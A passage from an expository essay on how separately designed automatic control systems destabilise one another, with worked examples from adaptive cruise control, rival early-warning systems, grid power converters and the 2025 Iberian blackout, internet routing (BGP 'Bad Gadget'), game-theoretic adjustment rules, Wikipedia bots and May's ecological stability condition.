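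In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Over more than 1,200 miles in all, the test cars followed a lead car under adaptive cruise control as it changed speed according to a plan. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

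They then checked the result with a line of eight cars, a leader and seven identical followers at the shortest setting. The leader slowed by 6 mph, from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked more than the car ahead of it, and the last slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control and returned control to the driver. The slowdown grew by a factor of about 4.2 over seven cars, or an average of 23 per cent per car, not far below the booksellers' 27 per cent per round. A simulation based on the two-car tests underestimated this growth, with the last car slowing only to about 34 mph, well above the cut-off.

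The fitted models contain a sensing delay of between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds. Several of these values lie right up against the one-second ceiling that the researchers had set, so some true delays may be longer. But delay is not the whole explanation. If it is set to zero, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give becomes, for this model,

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

where k₁ is the strength of the car's response to an error in the gap and k₂ the strength of its response to a difference in speed. The fitted values put the left side between 0.3 and 0.9 for every car and setting. These cars would amplify disturbances even with instant sensors, because they respond too gently. A car that is slow to brake lets the gap shrink, and then it has to go below the leader's speed to open the gap again. Korbmacher and colleagues likewise blame manufacturers' preference for a smooth and comfortable ride.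 A mild response at each moment can thus add up to a gain above 1, and advice to "react less" would make this particular problem worse.

Other road tests mostly agree. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a Swedish test of five cars from four manufacturers, which found response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds and clear string instability, and a Hungarian test of ten cars with the same outcome. On Dutch public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to keep together. Gunter and colleagues found that disturbances still grew at the longest gap setting, but more slowly for most of their cars, and an analysis of a large European database found that long gaps promoted stability.

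Newer electric cars show the effect in a milder form. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving*, put three electric cars on cruise control behind a lead car on a straight road in Georgia and measured how much each car's speed varied as the leader sped up and slowed down. In all eight combinations of speed range and braking mode, the variation grew from the second car to the fourth, by factors of 1.15 to 2.2. The second car was a different model from the two behind it, which may explain part of this growth. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, found that electric cars on cruise control vary their speed less than combustion cars do. But for most of the analysis they split each line into pairs of neighbouring cars, and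 smoother driving in a pair doesn't show whether a long line is string stable.

It is less clear whether people do better. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a line of 25 cars with human drivers absorbed small disturbances, while a simulated line under cruise control turned them into six waves of stop-and-go traffic. It attributes the difference to drivers' habit of leaving disproportionately more room at higher speeds. But the comparison is between real people and a computer model, and other experiments point the other way. In a well-known Japanese test, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam with no outside cause. In the Georgia test, with ordinary two-pedal driving, variation grew from the second car to the third by 14 to 39 per cent under human control and by 7 to 22 per cent under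 cruise control. A test with three student drivers proves little, but it does show that human control does not by itself bring the gain below 1.

The order of the cars also matters. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, simulated mixed traffic with behaviour fitted to recordings of real human-driven and automated cars. In most conditions they examined, automated cars were more likely than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances from the car ahead, and the effect built up when automated cars travelled in clusters. An automated car may therefore do little harm between human drivers but contribute to a jam when it travels among other automated cars.

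Lines of cars are much more stable when the cars exchange messages by radio. In one experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, a line of four cars was string unstable with ordinary cruise control and string stable once the cars shared data. Each car could respond to what the others were doing or about to do, without waiting for the gap to change. Opposing command systems are less likely to share data this way because a general staff, unlike a motorist, usually has reason to hide what it is about to do.

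## What each side does not know about the other's system

The calculations so far treated the gains of both systems as known, but each side knows at most its own. In Raushenbakh's argument, this ignorance causes the planning mistakes. He explained in his chapter of Gromyko and Hellman's book that each side keeps its real design secret, so the other side's computers work from a model of it. Such a model is always imprecise and may in places be "downright false". He called the result a "lack of concordance" between the two sides' software. A plainer term is model mismatch, the difference between the other party's real system and the model of it in one's own.

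Engineers can replace a broken part or correct a programming error, but Raushenbakh thought they could never remove model mismatch, because the opponent withholds the information they would need.

### A safe design for the wrong opponent

Suppose A's designers believe that B answers each unit of A's activity with 0.8 units of its own. They give A a gain of 0.9, so they expect a loop gain of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is stable. But B's true gain is 1.3, so the real loop gain is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, which is unstable. The table shows A's activity under a lasting disturbance that initially makes A respond with one unit.

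| Trips round the loop | A's activity as its designers expect | A's real activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 27 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 153 |

B's designers may have been just as careful. If they believed that A's gain was 0.7 and chose 1.3 for B, they expected a loop gain of 0.91, which is also stable. Both teams did their arithmetic correctly, so checking it again would not reveal the problem.

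A safety margin helps up to a point. With A's gain at 0.9, the pair is stable as long as B's gain is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The designers could therefore have underestimated B's gain by 28 per cent of its true value without making the pair unstable, but in the example they underestimated it by 38 per cent. They could also design for a range of opponents. If they are sure only that B's gain lies between 0.5 and 2, they have to keep A's gain below 0.5. A general staff might well reject a system that answers every threat at less than half strength, and the designers would still have to guess the range because B's gain is secret.

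The first exchange gives A some evidence of the mismatch. A's designers expected B to respond to one unit of activity with 0.8, and B responds with 1.3. But this observation alone doesn't show which of two explanations accounts for the extra 0.5. B may react more strongly than the designers thought, in which case A should lower its gain, or B may have begun preparations of its own, in which case A should probably raise its readiness.

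Subtracting B's expected reaction, the remedy discussed earlier for Raushenbakh's table, can help even when A's model of B is poor. A then responds only to the unexplained 0.5 units, so the loop gain falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the pair is stable despite the mismatch. But an opponent who learned that A subtracts 0.8 could hide that much real preparation for every unit of A's activity.

### Decoys and concealment

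Rivals also have reasons to keep each other poorly informed. *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993) predicted decisive advantages for the side that can see through the fog of war while keeping its adversary in it. This strategy makes sense in battle, but before a war it can also endanger the side that uses it, because that side's safety depends on a feedback loop that includes the adversary's system.

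Besides hidden signs, Raushenbakh considered false targets, which one side launches to exaggerate the signs of an attack and weaken the other's deterrent. Designers then have to look for further signs that distinguish real targets from false ones. He expected the added uncertainty to make a wrong response more likely.

The earlier example of a system that watches for five signs shows that the two kinds of deception call for opposite design changes. Each sign had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in a real attack and a 10 per cent chance in a harmless incident. Suppose that decoys raise the 10 per cent to 30, or that concealment lowers the 80 per cent to 60.

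| Opponent's deception | Launch threshold | Chance of failing to respond to a real attack | Chance of launching in a harmless incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 signs | 26% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Decoys | 4 signs | 26% | about 1 in 32 |
| Decoys | 5 signs | 67% | about 1 in 410 |
| Concealment | 4 signs | 66% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Concealment | 3 signs | 32% | about 1 in 120 |

The designers can raise the threshold to five to counter decoys, but they then miss two attacks in three and still launch by mistake about five times as often as before. Lowering the threshold to three to counter concealment makes a mistaken launch almost 20 times as likely. The designers may not know which kind of deception they face.

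A second type of sensor gives only limited protection against false alarms. Sennott calculated how often a false radar alarm would arrive by chance while officers were still resolving a false satellite alarm, so that the two appeared to confirm each other. This would happen about once in 15 years with 100 false alarms a year from each type of sensor, and about once in 3.8 years with 200 from each. A decoy that looks like a missile to both sensors would trigger matching false alarms without any coincidence.

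Sennott also expected stealth technology to increase false alarms, because defenders whose radar detects less have to act on weaker evidence. A country that makes its bombers harder to detect may therefore make its opponent more likely to attack it by mistake.

### Power converters with secret software

Electricity grids offer the best measurements of what happens when separate makers' secret control systems interact. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, but most of the grid carries alternating current, so electronic devices called converters connect the two. A converter's software measures the voltage where the device connects to the grid and continually adjusts the current in response.

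Manufacturers closely guard the software in their converters. *Instability Detection Technologies in Power Electronics Dominated Systems* (2026), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, explains that detailed converter models are difficult to share because they contain the manufacturer's know-how. According to *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters* (2026), engineers lack detailed models in "all practical industrial cases".

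Many converters use a phase-locked loop, a control routine that tracks the grid voltage so the converter can time its current to match. Near large generators the grid is strong, and one converter's current hardly affects the voltage. On a weak grid, the current shifts the voltage that the converter is tracking. A nearby converter also measures this shift and responds, which disturbs the first. If the corrections arrive at the wrong moment in the cycle, they make the oscillation larger. *Grid forming and grid following inverters* identifies phase-locked loops as a major contributor to this instability, particularly on weak grids. ENTSO-E reports that interactions between converters have already caused instability, which developed within milliseconds, whereas older problems took seconds.

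Engineers can test a converter without seeing its software by measuring its impedance, the change in voltage divided by the change in current. They add a small wave of one frequency to the voltage, record the size and timing of the wave that appears in the current, and repeat this at other frequencies. They then find the impedance of the grid as seen from the same connection point. A voltage wave V makes the converter change its current by V divided by the converter's impedance. Multiplying this current by the grid's impedance gives the size of the voltage wave that comes back, so the loop gain at each frequency is

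grid impedance / converter impedance

If the converter and the grid are each stable alone and this ratio is below 1 at every frequency, they are stable together. If the ratio exceeds 1 at some frequency, stability depends on whether the returning wave reinforces the original or works against it. Engineers test this with the Nyquist criterion, plotting the ratio's size and timing at all frequencies as one curve and checking whether the curve encircles a critical point. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Vendor, Multi-Terminal HVDC Systems* (2021) applies the general form of this test to direct-current grids, treating each maker's converter as a black box.

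Suppose a converter has an impedance of 10 ohms at some frequency and the grid has an impedance of 6 ohms. The ratio of grid to converter impedance is 0.6, so the converter passes. A second identical converter at the same point also passes when engineers test it alone. Together the two respond twice as strongly to any change in voltage, so their joint impedance is 5 ohms. The ratio is then 1.2, and whether they oscillate depends on timing.

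The test uses small waves, so it describes the converter only near the operating state in which the engineers measured it. A converter can behave quite differently when it is close to its current limit or has new software. The grid also changes, and ENTSO-E warns that a minor change in the grid's layout can start an interaction between nearby converters. Small waves also can't reveal the effect of a protective relay, which does nothing until the voltage crosses a threshold and then disconnects the whole plant.

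### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. At 12:03, the Iberian grid had begun to oscillate at 0.63 cycles per second. That oscillation lasted between four and five minutes, and a slower one followed at 12:19. Operators in Spain reduced exports to France and switched in 11 transmission lines to calm the two oscillations. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) shows the damping of the first oscillation rising from near zero to about 6 per cent at around 12:08. At 6 per cent, an oscillation halves in size about every three seconds.

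Specialists disagree about what caused the oscillation. Kritzinger (2026), in *Modern system, modern rules*, attributes the instability to a feedback loop between the controls of several devices, none of which had to malfunction, but adds that investigators have not fully established what interacted with what. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, blames faulty controls at a single solar plant. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, also describe a forced oscillation caused by one converter. If one plant was at fault, the oscillation was an ordinary malfunction, which Raushenbakh excluded from his argument. The oscillation is therefore uncertain evidence for his claim about systems that work perfectly.

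The collapse that followed is a clearer case of automatic systems triggering one another. The operators' measures had calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Many wind and solar plants were holding it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that shifts energy back and forth. When the voltage at a plant rose too high, a relay disconnected the plant to protect its equipment. The plant then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at neighbouring plants and set off their relays.

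The first large disconnection came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts followed within about two seconds. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

A mismatch between the plants' expected and actual behaviour contributed to this. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the investigators' presentation of their findings, states that many protection settings diverged from the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators also gave less voltage support than the rules required. Anyone who predicted these plants'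 behaviour from the written requirements would have expected them to stay connected longer and give more voltage support than they did.

Even an accurate picture might not have prevented the blackout, since the investigators found several other weaknesses. For example, some of the equipment that lowers voltage relied on staff to switch it by hand, which was far too slow. The mismatch could arise without any owner deceiving anyone. Plants with wrong settings had run for some time without causing a blackout, and their settings mattered most when many of them were exposed to the same high voltage at once.

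### What grid companies can demand

European engineers are trying to find such interactions before they build direct-current grids with converters from several makers. *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* (Despouys, Rault and colleagues, 2018) describes the Best Paths project, in which three manufacturers supplied detailed models built to a common specification. The researchers validated each model alone and then combined them in more than 1,000 simulated scenarios. About 15 per cent of the scenarios showed real problems between the manufacturers' systems, so a shared specification and successful individual tests still leave many conflicts undetected. The percentage is not an estimate of how often real grids would fail, because the researchers chose the scenarios.

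A larger project, InterOPERA, began in 2023 on the premise that converters from different makers could not yet work together in direct-current grids. CORDIS's *Enabling interoperability of multi-vendor HVDC grids*, a European Commission progress report, describes a planned test system with five connected stations and a legal framework for sharing models. Bonnet, Bakhshi-Jafarabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Testing models and physical C&P replicas prior to interaction studies*, report that seven manufacturers supplied control software as compiled files, which other engineers can run without reading the original code. Two laboratories combined these files and could begin the first interaction tests. Physical copies of the control equipment worked with one manufacturer's equipment at a time, but the laboratories were still struggling to run several manufacturers' copies together in real time.

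All of this depends on powers that military rivals lack. A grid company can require a working model before it connects a plant, and it can disconnect a plant that disturbs the grid, which ENTSO-E considers the most efficient response so far. Regulators can punish owners who break the rules. Bialek notes that in April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies over the blackout. But these powers have limits. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the investigators' complaint that they could not determine why some plants had disconnected because the owners had no recordings.

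A general staff cannot demand its opponent's software, and any data it does receive may be false. It could imitate the impedance test by sending a few aircraft towards the border and watching which radars switch on. But the other side might count the flight as a danger sign, and a peacetime reply is weak evidence of how the same forces would respond in a crisis. Unlike a converter, whose response to a test wave doesn't normally depend on who is measuring it, an opponent that suspects a test can order its radars to stay silent until the aircraft have gone.

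## Rules that leave the combined system no resting point

Two systems can also fail to settle even when responses neither grow nor arrive late and each party knows the other's rule exactly. Suppose a military radio can use either of two channels and an enemy jammer can block one channel at a time. The radio's program changes channel whenever the jammer is on the same one, and the jammer's program moves to whichever channel the radio is using. Both start on channel 1.

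| Radio | Jammer | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | Channel 1 | Radio moves to 2 |
| Channel 2 | Channel 1 | Jammer moves to 2 |
| Channel 2 | Channel 2 | Radio moves to 1 |
| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Jammer moves to 1 |

A resting point is a joint state in which no party's rule requires a change. This pair of programs has none, because each of the four states breaks one of the two rules. The fourth move restores the first state, and the cycle repeats for as long as both programs run. A longer delay between moves only slows the cycle. Either program is stable if the other stays put, because it then changes channel at most once.

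Suppose each party in a ring has two options and either copies the party before it or does the opposite. The ring has a resting point if the number of parties doing the opposite is even, and none if it is odd. This is because each of those parties reverses the choice as it passes round the ring, and at a resting point the choice has to come back the way it started. The jammer copies and the radio reverses, so there is one reversal and no resting point. An odd number of reversals makes the loop a correcting one, which could settle somewhere in the middle if the responses were graded, but there is no option between channel 1 and channel 2.

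### How networks choose routes

The internet is the largest system in which this problem could arise. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) counts 75,160 separately run networks in 2023, each belonging to an organisation such as an internet provider, a university or a company. These networks exchange routes to distant addresses using a common set of rules, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

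For each destination, a network receives from its neighbours the paths they are using. It discards any path that runs through itself, selects one of the rest and announces its choice to its neighbours, which then choose again. The network selects the path its operator ranks highest, and path length matters only between paths ranked equally. Operators often keep these rankings secret, sometimes under non-disclosure agreements.

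Routes would always settle if every network took the shortest path, but they may never settle if networks can prefer longer ones. Griffin and Wilfong showed this in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999) with an example they called Bad Gadget.

### Bad Gadget

Three networks, 1, 2 and 3, each have a direct link to network 0, which holds the destination. They also have links to one another. Each prefers to go through one particular neighbour, provided that the neighbour is using its own direct link:

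- Network 1 prefers the route 1-3-0 to 1-0.
- Network 2 prefers 2-1-0 to 2-0.
- Network 3 prefers 3-2-0 to 3-0.

Such preferences can be reasonable, for example if the direct links are slow. In the table, all three networks start on their direct links and then re-evaluate their routes one at a time.

| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All use their direct links | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
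| 1 | 1 switches to its favourite route | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 2 | 3 switches to its favourite route | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 3 | 1 has lost the route 3-0 and goes back | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 4 | 2 switches to its favourite route | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 5 | 3 has lost the route 2-0 and goes back | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| 6 | 1 switches to its favourite route | 1-3-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| 7 | 2 has lost the route 1-0 and goes back | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |

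Step 7 restores the state after step 1, so the changes never end. Changing the order of moves wouldn't help, because no stable state exists. In a stable state, each network would go direct exactly when its preferred neighbour did not. Following this rule around the ring of three reverses the choice three times, so each network would have to both go direct and not go direct.

Two networks that each prefer to go through the other make two reversals and have two resting points. At each resting point, one network goes direct and the other goes through it. The networks can still oscillate if both switch at the same instant every time, but Griffin and Wilfong point out that they settle as soon as either one acts alone.

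Traffic can still get through when routes never stop changing. *Routing regardless of Network Stability* (Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong, 2013) treats packet delivery separately from route stability, and Bad Gadget shows why. If the networks change routes one at a time, as in the table, every packet still arrives, though sometimes by a detour. If all three change at once, they alternate between three direct routes and three indirect ones. In the indirect state, network 1 sends its packets to 3, which sends them to 2, which sends them back to 1.

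*On the Stable Paths Problem* (2010) defines a fractional version of the routing problem, in which networks can split their choice among routes, and shows that it always has a solution. In Bad Gadget, each network would put half its weight on the direct route and half on the indirect one. Ordinary BGP doesn't allow this because a router has to select a single best route for each destination.

### Telling in advance whether routes will settle

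Even if engineers collected everyone's policies, they would have no known method of checking for a resting point that stays fast on every case as the cases grow. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, proved that this problem is NP-complete. Bad Gadget has only 16 possible routing trees that reach all the networks, few enough for Griffin and Wilfong to rule out by hand. A system of ten networks and a destination, all linked to one another, has about 2.4 billion.

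Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to settle the question, because separate owners hold the policies. *Interdomain Routing and Games* proves that, in the worst case, the amount of information the networks must exchange for this grows exponentially with the number of networks. Both results concern the hardest cases. Real policies may be much easier to check, but their owners would still have to reveal them.

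A finding that the system is stable might not last either. Griffin and Wilfong describe three networks that all reach a popular website through a fourth, high-quality network. Their routes are stable. Each also has a backup preference in case its main route fails, but one of these is out of date because overworked administrators have not updated it. When the link between the fourth network and the website breaks, the backup preferences take effect and together form a Bad Gadget. No one had noticed the conflict because the backups had never been used.

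According to *BGP Stability is Precarious* (2011), essentially any change to how BGP routers choose routes can cause oscillation in some network that would otherwise settle. Even reversing a tie-breaking rule, so that the router with the highest identification number wins instead of the lowest, can do this. But the same change can also make a network settle that would otherwise oscillate, so the finding is not a reason to avoid changing the protocol.

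Griffin and colleagues showed that networks always settle if their policies contain no "dispute wheel", a ring of networks in which each ranks a route through the next at least as high as a route of its own. Without a dispute wheel, the policies have exactly one resting point, the networks always reach it, and they still settle after any links fail. Some sets of policies with a dispute wheel also settle, so finding one shows only that the networks might not.

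### The Gao-Rexford conditions

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, found a way to avoid the central check. They started from who pays whom. A customer network pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their customers free of charge. The routes settle under these conditions:

- A network tells its customers about all its routes, but tells its providers and peers only about its own addresses and its customers'.
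- No network is, directly or through a chain of others, a provider of its own provider.
- Each network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or a provider.

Within these limits, operators can rank routes as they like and keep the ranking secret. Gao and Rexford proved that the networks then reach a resting point from any starting state and in any order of moves, as long as every network keeps getting a turn. They also proved that this remains true if links or whole networks disappear.

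Their proof goes through the hierarchy twice, first upward from customers to providers. A network's customer routes depend only on networks below it, which have already chosen their routes, and the network never replaces a customer route with one from a provider. The second pass goes downward and covers networks that have no customer route. Their providers have already chosen their routes, and their peers offer them only customer routes, which the first pass fixed.

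In Gao and Rexford's version of Bad Gadget, network 3 breaks the conditions because it prefers a route through its provider, network 2, to the direct route to its customer, network 0. If network 3 keeps to the direct route, the cycle in the table stops after step 1. It can make this change alone, without knowing why the other two networks were switching routes.

The conditions also suit the operators' interests, since a network doesn't have to pay a customer to carry traffic. This is probably why they work without enforcement. The keeper of a public register could quickly check the second condition from a list of who provides for whom, without seeing anyone's preferences.

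Wang, Schapira and Rexford (2009), in *Neighbor-Specific BGP*, propose changing the routers instead. When network 3 starts sending its own traffic through network 2, it stops offering network 1 its direct route, 3-0, although that link still works. Under the proposal, network 3 would choose a route for each neighbour separately, from those it is willing to offer that neighbour. It could then keep offering 3-0 to network 1 while using 3-2-0 itself. If all three networks did this, each would get its favourite route and the changes would stop. A single provider can adopt the method by changing the software on its own routers.

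### How well real networks comply

Compliance is common but far from complete. Kastanakis and colleagues report that a 2003 study of 62 networks found preferences that mostly followed the Gao-Rexford pattern, although seven networks treated at least a tenth of their neighbours differently. In *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild* (2015), Anwar, Niaz and colleagues traced paths to large content providers and found that 64.7 per cent of routing decisions fitted the model. But their test also required each network to take the shortest permitted path, which is not necessary for stability. Only 8.3 per cent of decisions failed on both counts. The researchers also had to infer who pays whom, so some apparent violations may come from wrong inferences.

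The hierarchy on which the conditions rely has flattened. Links between peers made up 13 per cent of known links in 1998 and 69 per cent in 2023, and Kastanakis and colleagues found that path choices depend less on business relationships than they did 20 years earlier. Some networks give neighbours of different types the same preference. Gao and Rexford allow a network to rank peers equally with customers, but only if groups of peers also form a hierarchy with no cycles. As violations rise, the proof covers less of the internet, although routes may still settle because the conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

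*On incremental deployability* (2018) describes routing between networks as mostly stable and attributes this to common practice in setting policies. In 1999 Griffin and Wilfong knew of no real-world instability caused by conflicting policies, and two years later Gao and Rexford wrote that such divergence "has not occurred yet". Gao and Rexford did mention a related oscillation. A network with several links to a neighbour can attach a number to each route to indicate which link it prefers the neighbour to use, and some routers compare these numbers only between routes from the same network. Such a router may then rank route r above s, s above t, and t above r. Other researchers had just shown that this circular ranking can keep routes changing, and no general remedy existed.

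The early reports are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because a policy conflict is hard to recognise. Griffin and colleagues note that a conflict looks the same to an operator as an unstable router or a defective connection. Routes also change for reasons unrelated to a missing resting point. *Analysis of Path-vector Routing Stability* (2012) distinguishes instability caused by policies from instability caused by the protocol itself. Operators can make routers ignore a route that changes too often, but if a policy conflict is the cause, the oscillation just continues in "slow motion".

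### Adjusting without knowing what the other side wants

The Gao-Rexford conditions work because each party knows something about the others' interests, namely that customers pay. A more ambitious designer might look for an adjustment rule that leads to a resting point whatever the other parties want.

In game theory, the standard resting point is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Parties may also choose at random, with set probabilities. If the radio and the jammer each pick a channel by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing its probabilities. When random choice is allowed, every game with a finite number of parties and options has at least one equilibrium, but reaching it is difficult.

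Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of rules cannot do this in every game. In their class, each party *i* changes its choice *x*ᵢ continuously at a rate

xᵢ′ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

where *x* lists the current choices of all the parties and *u*ᵢ is party *i*'s own payoff function, which gives the value of every possible outcome to that party. The rule F has to be smooth. It involves no chance, and it has no memory beyond what *x* contains. Hart and Mas-Colell call it "uncoupled" because party *i*'s rule does not depend on the other parties' payoffs. The systems are still coupled in the sense used so far, since each reacts to what the others do.

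The theorem states that when each party can see what the others are doing but not what they want, no rule for adjusting their behavior guarantees convergence to equilibrium, even among games that have only one equilibrium. Convergence here means that the parties reach the equilibrium from every starting point and that small departures from it die away at an exponential rate. The result depends only on this limit on what the parties can see, and it holds whether or not they act sensibly.

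One of the two examples in the proof is essentially Bad Gadget with random choices allowed. Each of three parties has two options and gains by differing from the next party in the ring. At the only equilibrium, each party chooses either option half the time. Suppose party 3's payoffs change slightly, so that party 1's equilibrium odds become 51 per cent while the other two stay at 50. Party 1's rule does not depend on party 3's payoffs, so the rule is unchanged, but it must now come to rest at 51 per cent. It must therefore also stay at 51 per cent in the old game while the others are at 50. The same holds for every figure close to 50, so party 1's rule does not move it back toward 50 while the others are there.

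The other two rules lack this pull for the same reason. The terms −x and −y supplied it in the earlier equations for two systems that grow together. Without such terms, the growth rates of the three independent kinds of departure from equilibrium add up to zero, so they can't all be negative, and at least one kind of departure does not die away.

The result has several limits, some of which Hart and Mas-Colell list. Uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium in particular families of games, including two-party games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The radio and the jammer are playing such a game, so each can infer the other's payoffs from its own. Uncoupled rules can also reach a "correlated" equilibrium, in which the parties' choices are linked as if by a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Other rules stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

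Chance and memory help as well. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), parties play the same game repeatedly and remember only the last two rounds. They can still find an equilibrium in which no party's choice is random, if one exists. A party repeats its choice if no one changed theirs between the two rounds and its own was the best reply to the others. Otherwise it picks at random. Bad Gadget has no such equilibrium, so the search there would never end. *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* cites Foster and Young's "regret testing", a 2006 method for parties that don't know they have an opponent.

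Random search can be very slow. With 20 parties, two options each and a single resting point, a random draw finds it about once in a million attempts. That may be acceptable for software that can try thousands of settings a second with little harm. It would be a terrible way to choose alert levels, since every unsuccessful attempt is a military move that the other side can see.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

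Volunteers run many small programs, or bots, that edit Wikipedia automatically. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) tracked these bots from 2001 to 2010 and found that those meant to support the encyclopedia often undid one another's edits. These "fights" sometimes continued for years. This looks like the radio and the jammer on a large scale, and newspapers reported it as a war between bots.

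Later the same year, *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) re-examined the evidence. Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reversals by edit summary, looked at what the bots were doing at the time, and concluded that the supposed conflicts were overwhelmingly routine and productive work. As GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* explains, some ordinary maintenance requires one bot to undo another's edit. For example, one bot might label an article as locked when an administrator locks it, and another might remove the label when the lock ends. If administrators lock the article every year, the two bots will undo each other's edits for years even though their rules don't conflict.

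Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger argument, because a count of reversals can't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires knowing whether anything outside the loop changed between one reversal and the next. Bots with incompatible rules would keep undoing each other on an article that nobody else touched, whereas the labelling bots would stop as soon as the administrators stopped making changes. Researchers can check this in Wikipedia's public edit history. A network operator who sees a route appear and disappear has no such record of what the other networks were doing or why.

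## What changes when many systems are coupled

Most of the loops described so far contain only two or three systems. A larger group can be unstable even when every pair within it is stable. This instability is an emergent property, meaning one that the whole has and no part has alone. In some cases it can be calculated or measured.

The simplest case extends the earlier pair of equations. Suppose that *n* systems each return to rest at a rate of 1 when left alone, and that each responds with strength *k* to every other. If all of them rise together, each one responds to *n* − 1 others, so their common level grows at the rate

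−1 + (n − 1)k

| Number of systems | Growth rate with k = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | +0.2 |

Any group of two, three or four of these systems is stable, but adding a fifth identical system makes the group unstable. The loop gain between any two of them is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so even if rivals agreed to test their systems in pairs, they would find nothing wrong.

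### May's condition

Real groups are less uniform than this. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May asked what happens when the links are random. Most ecologists then believed that ecosystems are complex because complexity helps keep them stable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic against that view.

May's model has S parts, each of which returns to rest at a rate of 1 on its own. Any part affects any other with probability C. The strength of each effect is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, with standard deviation s. When S is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

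s √(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1.

The earlier pair had two independent patterns of departure from rest, the sum and the difference of x and y, each with its own growth rate. A system with S parts has S such patterns. Each rate is a complex number whose real part gives growth or decay and whose imaginary part gives oscillation. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that the rates of a large random system fill a disk centred on the self-damping rate, here −1, with radius s√(SC). The system is stable if the whole disk lies left of zero. The square root appears because about SC other parts act on each part, and effects with random signs partly cancel.

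With s = 0.3 and C = 0.1, a system of 100 parts gives 0.3 × √10 = 0.95 and is stable. A system of 200 parts gives 0.3 × √20 = 1.34 and is unstable. The limit is about 111 parts. The larger system is unstable because about 20 others act on each part, instead of about 10. The strength of the links and each part's own tendency to return to rest are the same in both systems.

May also noticed that the arrangement of the links affects stability. Using results from Gardner and Ashby's earlier computer study of smaller systems, he calculated that systems of 12 parts with 15 per cent of the possible links would essentially never be stable. If the same share of links was grouped into three separate blocks of four parts, about 35 per cent of the systems would be stable. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of blocks, since these blocks have no links between them.

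### Real systems are not random

The main objection to May is that many complex natural systems last, such as tropical forests, coral reefs and intertidal communities (Jacquet and colleagues, 2016). If May's mathematics is right, these systems must differ from random ones in some way that affects their stability. According to *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System*, Cohen and Newman showed 12 years after May that his condition can fail even for some kinds of random matrix.

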